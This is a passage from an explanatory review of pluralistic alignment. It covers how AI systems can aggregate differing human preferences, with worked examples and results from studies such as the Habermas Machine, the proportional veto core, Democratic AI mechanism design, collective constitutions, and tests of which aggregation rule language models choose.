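- For distributional pluralism, it estimates the probability of each answer after reading each comment separately, and the system takes a weighted average of the estimates. The weights can come from population data, such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

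The method improved results for all three forms. On average, its responses covered 68.5 percent more of the values that a reference dataset lists for each situation. In a test of the steerable form, the main model had to name the most common survey answer among Americans with a given characteristic. With ChatGPT, the method was 56.4 percent accurate, compared with 53.1 percent for the best alternative. With Llama 2, it was 50.8 percent accurate, compared with 45.6 percent for the best alternative.

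The choice of communities affected who benefited. In the steerable test, the relative gain was 12.8 percent for questions about supporters of a political party, compared with 8.9 percent overall, probably because the community models had learned from political texts. Feng and colleagues note that developers can add a model for any community that the system represents poorly, but someone must first notice that the community is poorly represented.

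One of the distributional tests did not measure people's views, because it counted an even split between two actions as the correct answer to morally ambiguous dilemmas. The main models are also old, and newer ones may need less help. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a single small model to present several perspectives by itself.

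### Learning what one user likes

Personalization goes further and adapts responses to each individual. Training a separate reward model for every user would take far too much data, so Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's preferences are combinations of a few shared ingredients. User i's reward for response y to prompt x is

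rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λᵢ_Jφ_J(x, y)

The base functions φ are the same for everyone, and only the weights λ differ. If φ₁ measures formality and φ₂ measures length, someone who likes short, casual answers has negative weights on both. The system learns a new user's weights by showing them pairs of responses and asking which response in each pair they prefer. It chooses each pair to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

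The team tested this on 28 volunteers. The system learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices, and the volunteer then chose 15 times between a standard GPT-4o response and a personalized version. They preferred the personalized version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57.4 to 76.6 percent). Other methods also start from shared components, including those in Bose and colleagues' *LoRe* (2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). The latter method needs a few dozen choices from each new user.

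A later study found no benefit from the personal part of such models. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a shared component and a personal deviation, then tested the effect of removing the deviation. They studied 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices between chatbot responses, with a median of 225 choices per user. The full model predicted about 67 percent of new choices correctly, 3 percentage points more than the general-purpose reward model it started from. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For new users, learning a deviation from five choices made predictions 1.2 points less accurate, and even 50 choices brought no gain. On PRISM, another dataset with participants from many countries, a model fitted to one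 user predicted that user's choices no better than a model fitted to someone else.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. On artificial users with built-in differences, each user's own weights predicted 91 percent of choices in one test, while a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52 percent. Eldagla and colleagues therefore don't conclude that real people lack individual preferences. Those preferences may be weaker than the artificial ones or take a form the model cannot represent. The researchers also report that a data-processing bug affected the accuracies published for *LoRe*.

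The volunteers' 67 percent result does not contradict this. The experiment compared personalized responses with GPT-4o's defaults, but not with responses personalized for a different volunteer. If most volunteers liked longer answers than GPT-4o usually gave, making every answer longer would also have beaten the defaults. The base functions came from simulated users with tastes such as formal or informal writing. Shenfeld and colleagues also had to add simulated judgments to PRISM because its real users rarely rated the same responses. Personalization may well work for clear differences in style, but these studies give little evidence that it captures people's differences over values.

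Nearly all of the improvement that Eldagla and colleagues found came from a single reward fitted to everyone's pooled choices, which is the kind of aggregation personalization is supposed to avoid.

### How strong is the evidence?

Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and closely related topics that were public by October 14, 2026. Only 29 met their stricter criteria, which require a work to state which form of pluralism it pursues and to ground its method or evaluation in the judgments of identified people. Some works count more than once, for a total of 38 entries:

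| Form | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

The counts come from one collection of works and may not represent the whole field, but they suggest that evidence for Overton pluralism is thin. None of the qualifying works tests whether a system covers the views that particular countries or subgroups regard as reasonable. The table leaves out personalization because predicting one person's taste does not show that a system represents disagreement across a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) instead classifies personalization as a kind of steerable pluralism.

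As in the survey tests, errors about different groups can cancel out in the total. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size:

| | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer option A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The model's estimate is exactly right for the whole population but off by 60 percentage points for each group. A designer who counted everyone equally would lose nothing by relying on it. But suppose the decision affects the first group more, so the designer gives its members twice as much weight. Option A's weighted support is then 60 percent, but the model's estimate is 40 percent, so the designer would choose the wrong option.

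A small average error can also hide a missing minority. If people split 70, 20 and 10 percent over three answers and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0, it misplaces only 10 percent of people, but they are everyone who chose the third answer. For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both the share of people's views that a response covers and the share of views in the response that people actually hold. A system could raise the first by listing every position it can generate, but that would lower the second.

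Benchmarks may also overlap. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for example, tests a distributional method on GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on international surveys, and on VITAL, which consists of health-related questions from the same collection. Success on both is weaker evidence than success on two independent surveys.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that training models as assistants usually moved their answers further from those of real populations. SimBench later found this problem mainly on questions that divide people.

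### What each form leaves to the designer

An Overton response needs a test of which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or large parts of the population would agree with it, and they allow further restrictions for safety. They suggest, among other options, polling people and setting a minimum level of support. In the response about car-free streets, a 10 percent minimum would include the residents who want to keep the current access, but a 25 percent minimum would leave them out. A low minimum risks false balance, where a fringe view appears as strong as a well-supported one. Reporting how many people hold each view would help, but the designer would then have to decide which people to count.

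Halpern and colleagues face the same problem when they remove outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with the population far more often than the best possible function does. They prove that this removal need not harm calibration much, but the guarantee is useful mainly where people largely agree. In MultiPref, the average majority is only 63 percent, and under the theorem outliers could make up over half of the ensemble. Even with a better guarantee, someone would have to decide how unusual a view can be before the system drops it.

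With steerable pluralism, the user chooses the perspective, but the developer still decides which ones to permit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest disallowing hate speech, for example. The aggregation problem also recurs when a perspective belongs to a group. People with limited mobility may disagree about car-free streets, since some depend on cars and others would benefit from quieter roads. A system that answers on behalf of "people with limited mobility" must combine their views, and it may fall back on a stereotype.

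Distributional pluralism requires choosing a population whose views set the shares. Suppose that as many people commute into the city as live there, and that 20 percent of commuters want broad expansion, 30 percent want exemptions and 50 percent want to keep the current access. The shares for these three options are 50, 30 and 20 percent among residents alone, but 35, 30 and 35 percent among residents and commuters together. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is even less clear whose views should count.

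Equal weights are not neutral here, just as they were not for the parties in multi-party RLHF. Feng and colleagues have two community models for each of three political leanings, so adding one more left-leaning model would raise the left's share of the total weight from 33 to 43 percent. Wu and Bodhwani point out that estimating public opinion, protecting minorities and helping the worst-served group can each call for different weights.

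Pluralistic methods still require aggregation, but mistakes in it often matter less. If an overview includes a doubtful view, readers have a few extra sentences to read, whereas choosing the wrong response for everyone may leave most users dissatisfied.

### When everyone has to live with the same outcome

A chatbot can discuss car-free streets differently with every resident, but the city can adopt only one plan, so adapting to individuals doesn't help with this kind of decision. *LIVS* (2025) studies a similar case, in which community members compared images of possible public spaces by several criteria. About half of the comparisons were neutral, which the paper interprets as a sign of persistent tensions. It concludes that no single, fixed way of aligning a model resolves all local conflicts. Sorensen and colleagues also propose benchmarks that use a social welfare function to combine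 a jury's ratings, but somebody must still choose that function.

Personalization also fails when one user's request puts other people at risk. Someone who wants help tracking a former partner's movements would be happiest with a system that follows their preferences exactly. The former partner has more at stake but takes no part in the conversation, so a system that learns only from its users gives the former partner's interests no weight.

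A defender of pluralism can reply that most requests are different. If one person wants a short recipe and another wants a long one, both can have what they want, and nobody needs to rank their preferences. This is true of a large class of requests, and the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of its size. Safety was a factor in only 16 percent of the strongly divisive MultiPref pairs they sampled. If the rest were all private matters, letting users have their own way would settle about five in six strong disagreements over chatbot responses.

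That figure is only a guide. It would be higher if it included the safety questions that concern only the user, and lower if it excluded the disagreements about political content that affect other people. The sample also represents a dataset for training chatbots, not everything people ask them to do. Counting cases gives a disagreement about bullet points the same weight as one about dangerous instructions, and the remaining sixth probably contains most of the serious conflicts.

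Even private requests need a default, because a system has little information about a new user and many people never state a preference. When Eldagla and colleagues tested their model on new users, the shared reward did at least as well as any attempt to adapt, so a collective choice was the best available starting point. Someone must also decide which requests are private, whether that is a company alone or a company with public input. Treating a request as private means ignoring what some people want others to read, as in Sen's example of Prude and Lewd.

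As AI systems take more actions on people's behalf, a smaller share of their decisions will probably affect only the user. An assistant that drafts a letter can follow its user's taste, but one that schedules a hospital's operating rooms has to decide which patients wait.

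## What happens when prediction and the rule are built as separate parts?

When a group must share one outcome, a system can predict each member's preferences in one component and combine the predictions in another. Researchers at Google DeepMind have built several such systems and tested them with thousands of people. Because the components are separate, we can ask what each contributed and who decided how it would work.

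### One statement for a group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system that writes a statement a whole group can support. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them into small groups to discuss political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Each person wrote a short opinion. The system then worked in three steps:

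1. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model read one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how much that person would agree with it. It did this for every person and every candidate.
3. A welfare function turned each candidate's predicted scores into a single number, and the system showed the group the candidate with the highest number.

The welfare function came from the same family as in multi-party RLHF, which runs from the average score to the lowest score as aversion to inequality increases. It only ranks finished candidates, so a developer can change it without retraining either model. Suppose the reward model predicts these scores for five people, on a scale from 1 to 7:

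| Statement | Predicted agreement | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a clear position | 7, 7, 6, 6, 2 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Hedges | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

A system that maximizes the average shows the group the first statement, and one that maximizes the lowest score shows it the second.

When the system used the average as its welfare function, participants preferred its statements to those from the same language model with ordinary prompting more than 70 percent of the time. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65 percent of the time, though the people who wrote those opinions were not trying to find a consensus. In about half of the rounds, group members started on different sides of the question. In 41 percent of those rounds, at least one of the system's statements won some agreement from everyone. The statements also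 depended on the opinions of the particular people in the group. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement with the statement was about half a point lower on the seven-point scale.

Changing the welfare function made almost no difference. In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues chose statements by the average, the product or the lowest of the predicted scores, then asked people how much they agreed. None of the three functions did best on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only reliable difference was that statements chosen for their average score left the least satisfied member happier than statements chosen to protect that member. The researchers suggest that maximizing the average already favored statements that dissenters could accept, so the three functions tended to pick similar ones.

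The design may also have hidden the difference. All the candidates came from a model trained to write consensus statements, which may seldom write anything as divisive as the first statement in the table. Prediction errors may have contributed too. The lowest score depends on one prediction, so one error can lead to the wrong choice, whereas errors partly cancel in an average. If prediction errors did hide the difference, a more accurate reward model would bring each function closer to its goal, and the choice between functions would matter more than it did in 2022.

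Bakker and colleagues used the average for their main results because it was easy to interpret. They also assumed, for simplicity, that agreement scores were comparable between people. These choices were sensible for an experiment, but they were not based on what the participants wanted.

### The Habermas Machine

Many of the same researchers then built a successor with a different rule, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Like its predecessor, the machine writes 16 candidate statements and predicts each person's reaction to them, but it converts the predictions into rankings and holds a simulated election. It repeats this process to produce several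 winning statements. The group's members rank these themselves, and a second count picks one. They then critique it, the system revises it, and they vote again.

Every count uses the *Schulze method*, which compares two options by chains of majorities. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. In the earlier 23-person election, 12 people prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. The chain from B through C to A has strength 13, which exceeds A's majority of 12 over B, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, because its majority of 13 over C exceeds the strength of the chain from C through A to B, which is 12. B therefore wins.

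The team chose this method because near-identical candidates cannot split the vote under it, which is useful when a language model writes all the candidates. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), gives two reasons for caution about the older welfare functions. They rely on the questionable assumption that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and they may reward people who exaggerate. Both concerns are about what a rule should require and encourage, so a better reward model would not have resolved either.

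The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. One experiment compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. The mediator in each group was a member who had training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time. The system's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system would beat an experienced mediator. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

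The system also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on one side of a question and the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60. Across three sets of groups, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. It did seem to rise when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the AI.

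Participants moved toward the majority's side more often than toward the minority's. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. If discussion changes what people want, a perfect predictor could supply one complete preference profile for before the discussion and another for after it. Someone would still have to decide which profile to use, and which kinds of discussion improve people's preferences instead of merely changing them.

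To check whether the statements neglected minorities, Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numerical vectors and estimated how much each side's opinions had influenced the result. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and they had 29 percent of the influence on the first statement and 36 percent on the one revised after critiques. Someone who wants influence in proportion to numbers would prefer the first statement, while someone who worries about a tyranny of the majority might prefer the revised one. The group members preferred the revised statements about two-thirds of the time.

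A further test recruited 200 people to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social position. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose about as much as in the earlier test, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. This suggests that the earlier findings were not limited to people who take online surveys for money, though the same team ran both tests.

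### What the voting rule contributed

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report removing parts of the system and finding that the simulated election did the most to make the statements popular. But that election combines the predictor and the voting rule. Removing both together does not show whether the Borda count or another rule would have done as well with the same predictions.

The predictor needed data from people doing this particular task. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on participants' rankings, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that was given only instructions. Newer models may have closed that gap. Tessler and colleagues doubt that any model will predict preferences perfectly, and they worry that errors will affect some people more than others. A reward model may predict less accurately for people who express themselves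 less clearly or do not write standard English, which would make their votes in the simulated election partly wrong. They suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them make corrections.

Letting people rank the final statements gives some protection, because they can correct the predictor's mistakes about the statements they see. They still can't correct the rule, because the Schulze method counts their real votes as well as the predicted ones.

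The 2026 paper describes the voting rule as a "transparent lever" that a designer could adjust to give a minority more influence. It also outlines how the system might work for large numbers of people. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, with the machine looking for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could check the result at each stage, but this procedure is also a new aggregation rule. If a simple majority decided every stage, a view could prevail with the support of only 216 of the 1,000 residents, provided they sat six to a table at six tables in each of six groups. This is unlikely because the machine looks for compromise. Still, the seating plan could affect the outcome, and accurate predictions would make it easier for an organizer to design a plan that favors the result they want.

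*Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating the participants' side of the deliberation to AI representatives as well. However fast the mediator works, people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can take part. A representative has to predict what the person it represents would want, so prediction replaces more of what people did themselves in the Habermas Machine, but some rule must still combine what the representatives favor.

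### Should a minority be able to block a statement?

A majority can get its way under the Schulze method even if a large minority strongly objects. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it a poor rule for finding common ground. They accept that minorities influenced the Habermas Machine's statements on average, but want a guarantee that holds for every group.

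Their alternative is the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It contains every statement that no group of participants can block, and larger groups have more power to block. Thirty percent of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the possible statements to it. For forty percent of the participants, that threshold drops to 60 percent. In the earlier 100-person example, if the three responses count equally, the core contains only the partial answer, B, because 55 people can block A and 45 can block C.

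A case adapted from the paper shows how the proportional veto core differs from the Schulze method. A language model writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. Sixty people slightly prefer the insult, forty strongly object to it, and nobody cares which neutral summary is chosen. The insult beats each summary by 60 to 40, so it wins under the Schulze method. Under the proportional veto core, the forty can block it because they prefer 99 percent of the statements to it. The sixty could block a summary only if they preferred more than 40 percent of the statements to it, and they prefer only the insult.

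This protection depends on what the language model tends to write. Suppose half of its statements are versions of the insult, and people care only whether a statement is neutral or insulting. The forty now prefer 50 percent of the statements to an insult, too few to block it. The sixty prefer 50 percent to a neutral summary, enough to block every neutral one. Only the insults are left, though nobody's preferences have changed. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that designers must choose the source of statements carefully and that participants should find it acceptable. Among other options, they suggest having a model write from the perspectives of randomly chosen participants.

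The researchers tested several methods on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method and plurality sometimes chose statements well outside the core. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement usually came close to the core, although nobody had built the veto rule into them. These models did much worse when the researchers had not adapted them to the population.

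This is some evidence that general progress could supply part of what aggregation researchers are trying to build. A model that has read many compromises may learn to write statements that few people would want to block. But the preferences were artificial, and the test used the proportional veto core as its standard for a good statement. A developer who thinks the majority should prevail would judge the same statements differently.

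Another test shows how the verdict depends on the standard. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the Habermas Machine's method with best-of-N, which generates several candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. Language models judged the results by an egalitarian measure. Best-of-N did better, and giving the Habermas method up to 50 candidates did not clearly improve its results. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to help whoever likes the statement least, but the Schulze method is not designed to do that.

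Some critics object to seeking consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not treat consensus as the goal that should shape discussion. Tessler and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. If the skeptics stay away, the system can predict the remaining participants' preferences perfectly and still leave out part of the public.

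### An AI that learns to win votes

A group may also have money to divide. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI design a scheme for sharing the proceeds of a joint investment. In each round of their game, four players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and the scheme divides it among the players. One player, the "head", gets ten coins a round, while the other three get between two and ten each, depending on the version of the game.

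The researchers started with three schemes based on familiar ideas of fairness. Suppose the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each of the others puts in both of their 2. The 11 coins grow to 17.6, and the schemes divide them as follows:

| Scheme | How it divides the fund | Head player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
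| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

To find a more popular scheme, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to play and vote like the people they had observed. A second AI then tried schemes on these virtual players and learned to maximize the votes for its scheme. Finally, new groups of people played under the resulting scheme and one of the three originals, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

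The AI's scheme won 66 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 61 percent against the libertarian one and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. It resembled the liberal egalitarian scheme, but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian scheme, with 47 percent of the votes.

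Another experiment changed only the predictor. The team replaced the virtual players with idealized ones who learned to maximize their own earnings, and trained a new scheme to win their votes. When the starting amounts were unequal, this scheme gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. In games with real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. Of 736 people, 57 percent preferred the scheme trained on humanlike players. When everyone started with the same amount, the two schemes did equally well.

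More accurate prediction therefore produced a better scheme, but both schemes were meant to win votes, a goal the researchers set. They wanted to avoid giving the AI their own idea of fairness, so they let the players' votes decide. Majority approval is itself an idea of fairness, though, and the head player has only one vote in four. Being able to stop contributing protected that player better than the vote did. If contributions were compulsory, a scheme that gave the head player nothing might well win by three votes to one.

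Other teams have given similar systems different goals. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Economist, which sets taxes in a simulated economy. Its designers built it to maximize productivity multiplied by equality, without any vote. Suppose one tax policy produces 100 units of income with an equality score of 0.6, and another produces 80 with a score of 0.8. The AI Economist would choose the second, which scores 64 against 60 for the first. A majority of citizens might prefer either policy, depending on who gains from it. Even a perfect forecast of both policies' effects would not settle whether to count votes or multiply income by equality.

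### Public input to commercial chatbots

Developers have also asked the public how their chatbots should behave. Some train their models on a *constitution*, a written list of principles for the model's responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out that writing one also involves aggregation, because someone has to combine different views about the principles and decide what to do when the principles conflict.

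In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues, including researchers at the AI company Anthropic, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They trained a model on the resulting constitution and compared it with a model trained on one Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

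The participants voted on Polis, an online platform that sorts people into clusters with similar opinions. According to Chooi and colleagues, Polis favors statements that have high approval in every cluster. Suppose there are clusters of 80 and 20 people, and they vote on two principles:

| Principle | Approval in the cluster of 80 | Approval in the cluster of 20 | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
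| First | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A simple count ranks the first principle higher, while the Polis approach ranks the second higher. A model that predicted everyone's votes could fill in the table without asking them, but it would not show how much weight a cluster of 20 should have. In this project, the researchers decided whom to invite, how much agreement a principle needed, and how to edit and merge those that qualified.

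OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment exercise, described earlier, left even more to the company. OpenAI compared participants' rankings with its Model Spec to see where the public disagreed with its rules. It then treated the rankings as advice and decided which disagreements called for a change to the document. Even a perfect forecast of public opinion would have left that decision with OpenAI, unless it had agreed in advance to be bound by the result.

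## Could a capable AI find the rule by modeling what people think is fair?

People have opinions about fair procedure as well as about outcomes. Many would object if a developer let one person's ranking decide for everyone, even if they liked the result. A complete model of people would include these opinions, so an AI might be able to use it to work out the aggregation rule as well as everyone's preferences. This is a serious objection to step 3 of the argument, which holds that a preference profile does not imply a rule, because a profile that includes people's views about rules might imply one.

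### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), concerns what goal to give a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to write their own moral principles into such a system, because the principles might be wrong and humanity might never be able to remove them. He proposed that the AI instead work out what humanity would want and act on that.

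He uses *volition* to mean what a person would want with better understanding, which may differ from what they ask for. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. If it is actually in box B, his volition is for box B. The AI would *extrapolate* people's volitions by predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together.

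The extrapolated volitions might still conflict, and the AI would act only where they *cohere*. Yudkowsky says that coherence increases with how many people agree, how strongly they feel and how settled their views are, and decreases with opposition. Unlike in a simple majority vote, a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen.

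This description already contains part of an aggregation rule. If each person in the 60 percent has a preference of strength 0.1 and each person in the 10 percent has one of strength 1, the minority wins by 10 to 6. If the minority's preferences have strength 0.5 instead, the majority wins by 6 to 5. So someone has to put the strength of different people's preferences on one scale and decide how much extra weight opposition gets.

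Yudkowsky answers that these choices are provisional. He calls his proposal an *initial dynamic*, a starting process whose main purpose is to ask what process people would prefer. If humanity's extrapolated volition favored another way of combining views, or no such AI at all, the system would rewrite itself or shut down. The programmers would need a good enough starting rule, and the improvements would come from the model of humanity. In the same essay, he moves his rules about coherence from the core of the proposal to a list of optional additions and says he might abandon the idea within a year. The strategy of asking people's better-informed selves for the rule does not depend on those details.

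### What people choose as a compromise

The strategy works best if people largely agree about how to combine conflicting interests. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested this by asking American adults to choose between health policies that affected three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper medical visits. In one scenario, two of the three proposals reduced the cost of a visit as follows:

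| Proposal | First group saves | Second group saves | Third group saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The third proposal was worse on both measures. A utilitarian rule, which adds up the benefits, selects the unequal proposal. Moore and colleagues compared it with a *contractualist* rule, meant to reflect what the groups could agree on. Their version multiplies the benefits and selects the equal proposal, because a very small benefit for any group makes the product small.

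Participants chose the "best compromise" in scenarios where the two rules disagreed. Some saw only numbers, while others also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both.

| What participants saw | Chose as the product does | Chose as the sum does | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% |
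| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% |

Support for the product was higher even with the chart designed to display the sum. Support was probably lower with numbers alone because those participants were confused. When both rules favored the same proposal, only 42 percent of them chose it, compared with 64 to 76 percent of participants who saw charts. People also preferred the proposal with the highest product to the one that maximized the lowest benefit.

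The agreement is considerable, but the question may have encouraged it, since "best compromise" suggests a balanced result. As in the 100-person example, the product also depends on the zero point. If everyone begins with $100 and the rule multiplies the money they end up with instead of the money they save, the unequal proposal has the larger product, about 4.1 million to 3.4 million. Participants' choices therefore support the product only when it is calculated from gains over a particular starting point.

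Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice of rule would matter in three existing datasets of moral and social judgments. The sum and the product gave different answers in 0.7 to 1.5 percent of cases. They warn that these figures are rough and depend on how one turns each dataset into numbers. If the figures are typical, a developer could often use either rule, though even a small percentage of an AI system's decisions could be a very large number.

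### Choosing a principle without knowing who benefits

People may favor a rule because it benefits them. Rawls proposed removing this bias with a *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own position in it. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues applied the idea to an AI assistant in five online experiments with 2,508 participants.

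Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees, some in much richer fields than others. The other players were computer programs, although most participants believed they were people. The participant chose the assistant's principle, which was either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible by working in the richest fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the rest chose after.

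In four of the five experiments, choosing behind the veil increased the odds of picking the principle that helped the worst-off by a factor of between 2.2 and 9.3. In the second experiment, which had 890 participants, the factor was 2.6, which would raise a 50 percent share to 72 percent. A chart in Gabriel and McKee (2023), *How can we build human values into AI?*, shows that nearly three quarters of people behind the veil chose that principle. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth experiment, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". How a principle is described may therefore affect whether people treat the choice as a moral one.

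Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second experiment, 66 percent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept that principle when it no longer benefited them, compared with 30 percent of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Only 29 percent of those who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil kept that principle when it worked against them. Choices made behind the veil were more stable, but mainly when they favored the worst-off.

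These results favor Rawls over Harsanyi on what impartial people would choose, but fear of ending up last does not fully explain people's choices. In the first experiment, whether people mentioned fairness explained 51 percent of the variation in their choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk explained 6.5 percent.

Other experiments found support for different rules. Moore and colleagues cite work by Bruner in which people preferred the highest total to the best result for the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people liked a mixed rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the rest. Their own participants could choose between only two principles, so anyone who favored a mixed rule had to pick whichever seemed closer. According to *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), people also divide things differently when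 they know what the recipients need or deserve. Rules based only on benefits ignore that information. A model could learn from these studies that most people dislike leaving someone with almost nothing, and that the rule they favor depends on the alternatives and how they are described.

### Which rule do AI systems choose?

A developer might skip the surveys and let a capable model choose a fair rule. Moore and colleagues gave their scenarios to GPT-4, which favored the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But in one set of scenarios where both rules gave the same answer, GPT-4 reliably chose that answer only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product.

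Newer models calculate much better but still choose different rules. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. In one case, the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
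| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total rating, and D has the highest minimum rating. When the prompt told the models to choose a reasonable method themselves, GPT and Qwen recommended C, while Claude recommended D.

Du repeated this with 600 conflicts between the two rules in randomly generated ratings and 600 in real film ratings. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the highest sum, first when the prompt did not mention who should choose the method and then when it left the choice to the model:

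| Model | Random ratings, not mentioned | Random ratings, left to model | Film ratings, not mentioned | Film ratings, left to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

In nearly all other cases, the models chose the option whose lower rating was highest. Inability to calculate does not explain the differences, because the models made no mistakes in 1,500 trials in which Du told them which rule to apply. Running an identical prompt again changed the recommendation in 8 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the model, so the models did not follow a consistent rule that a developer could adopt.

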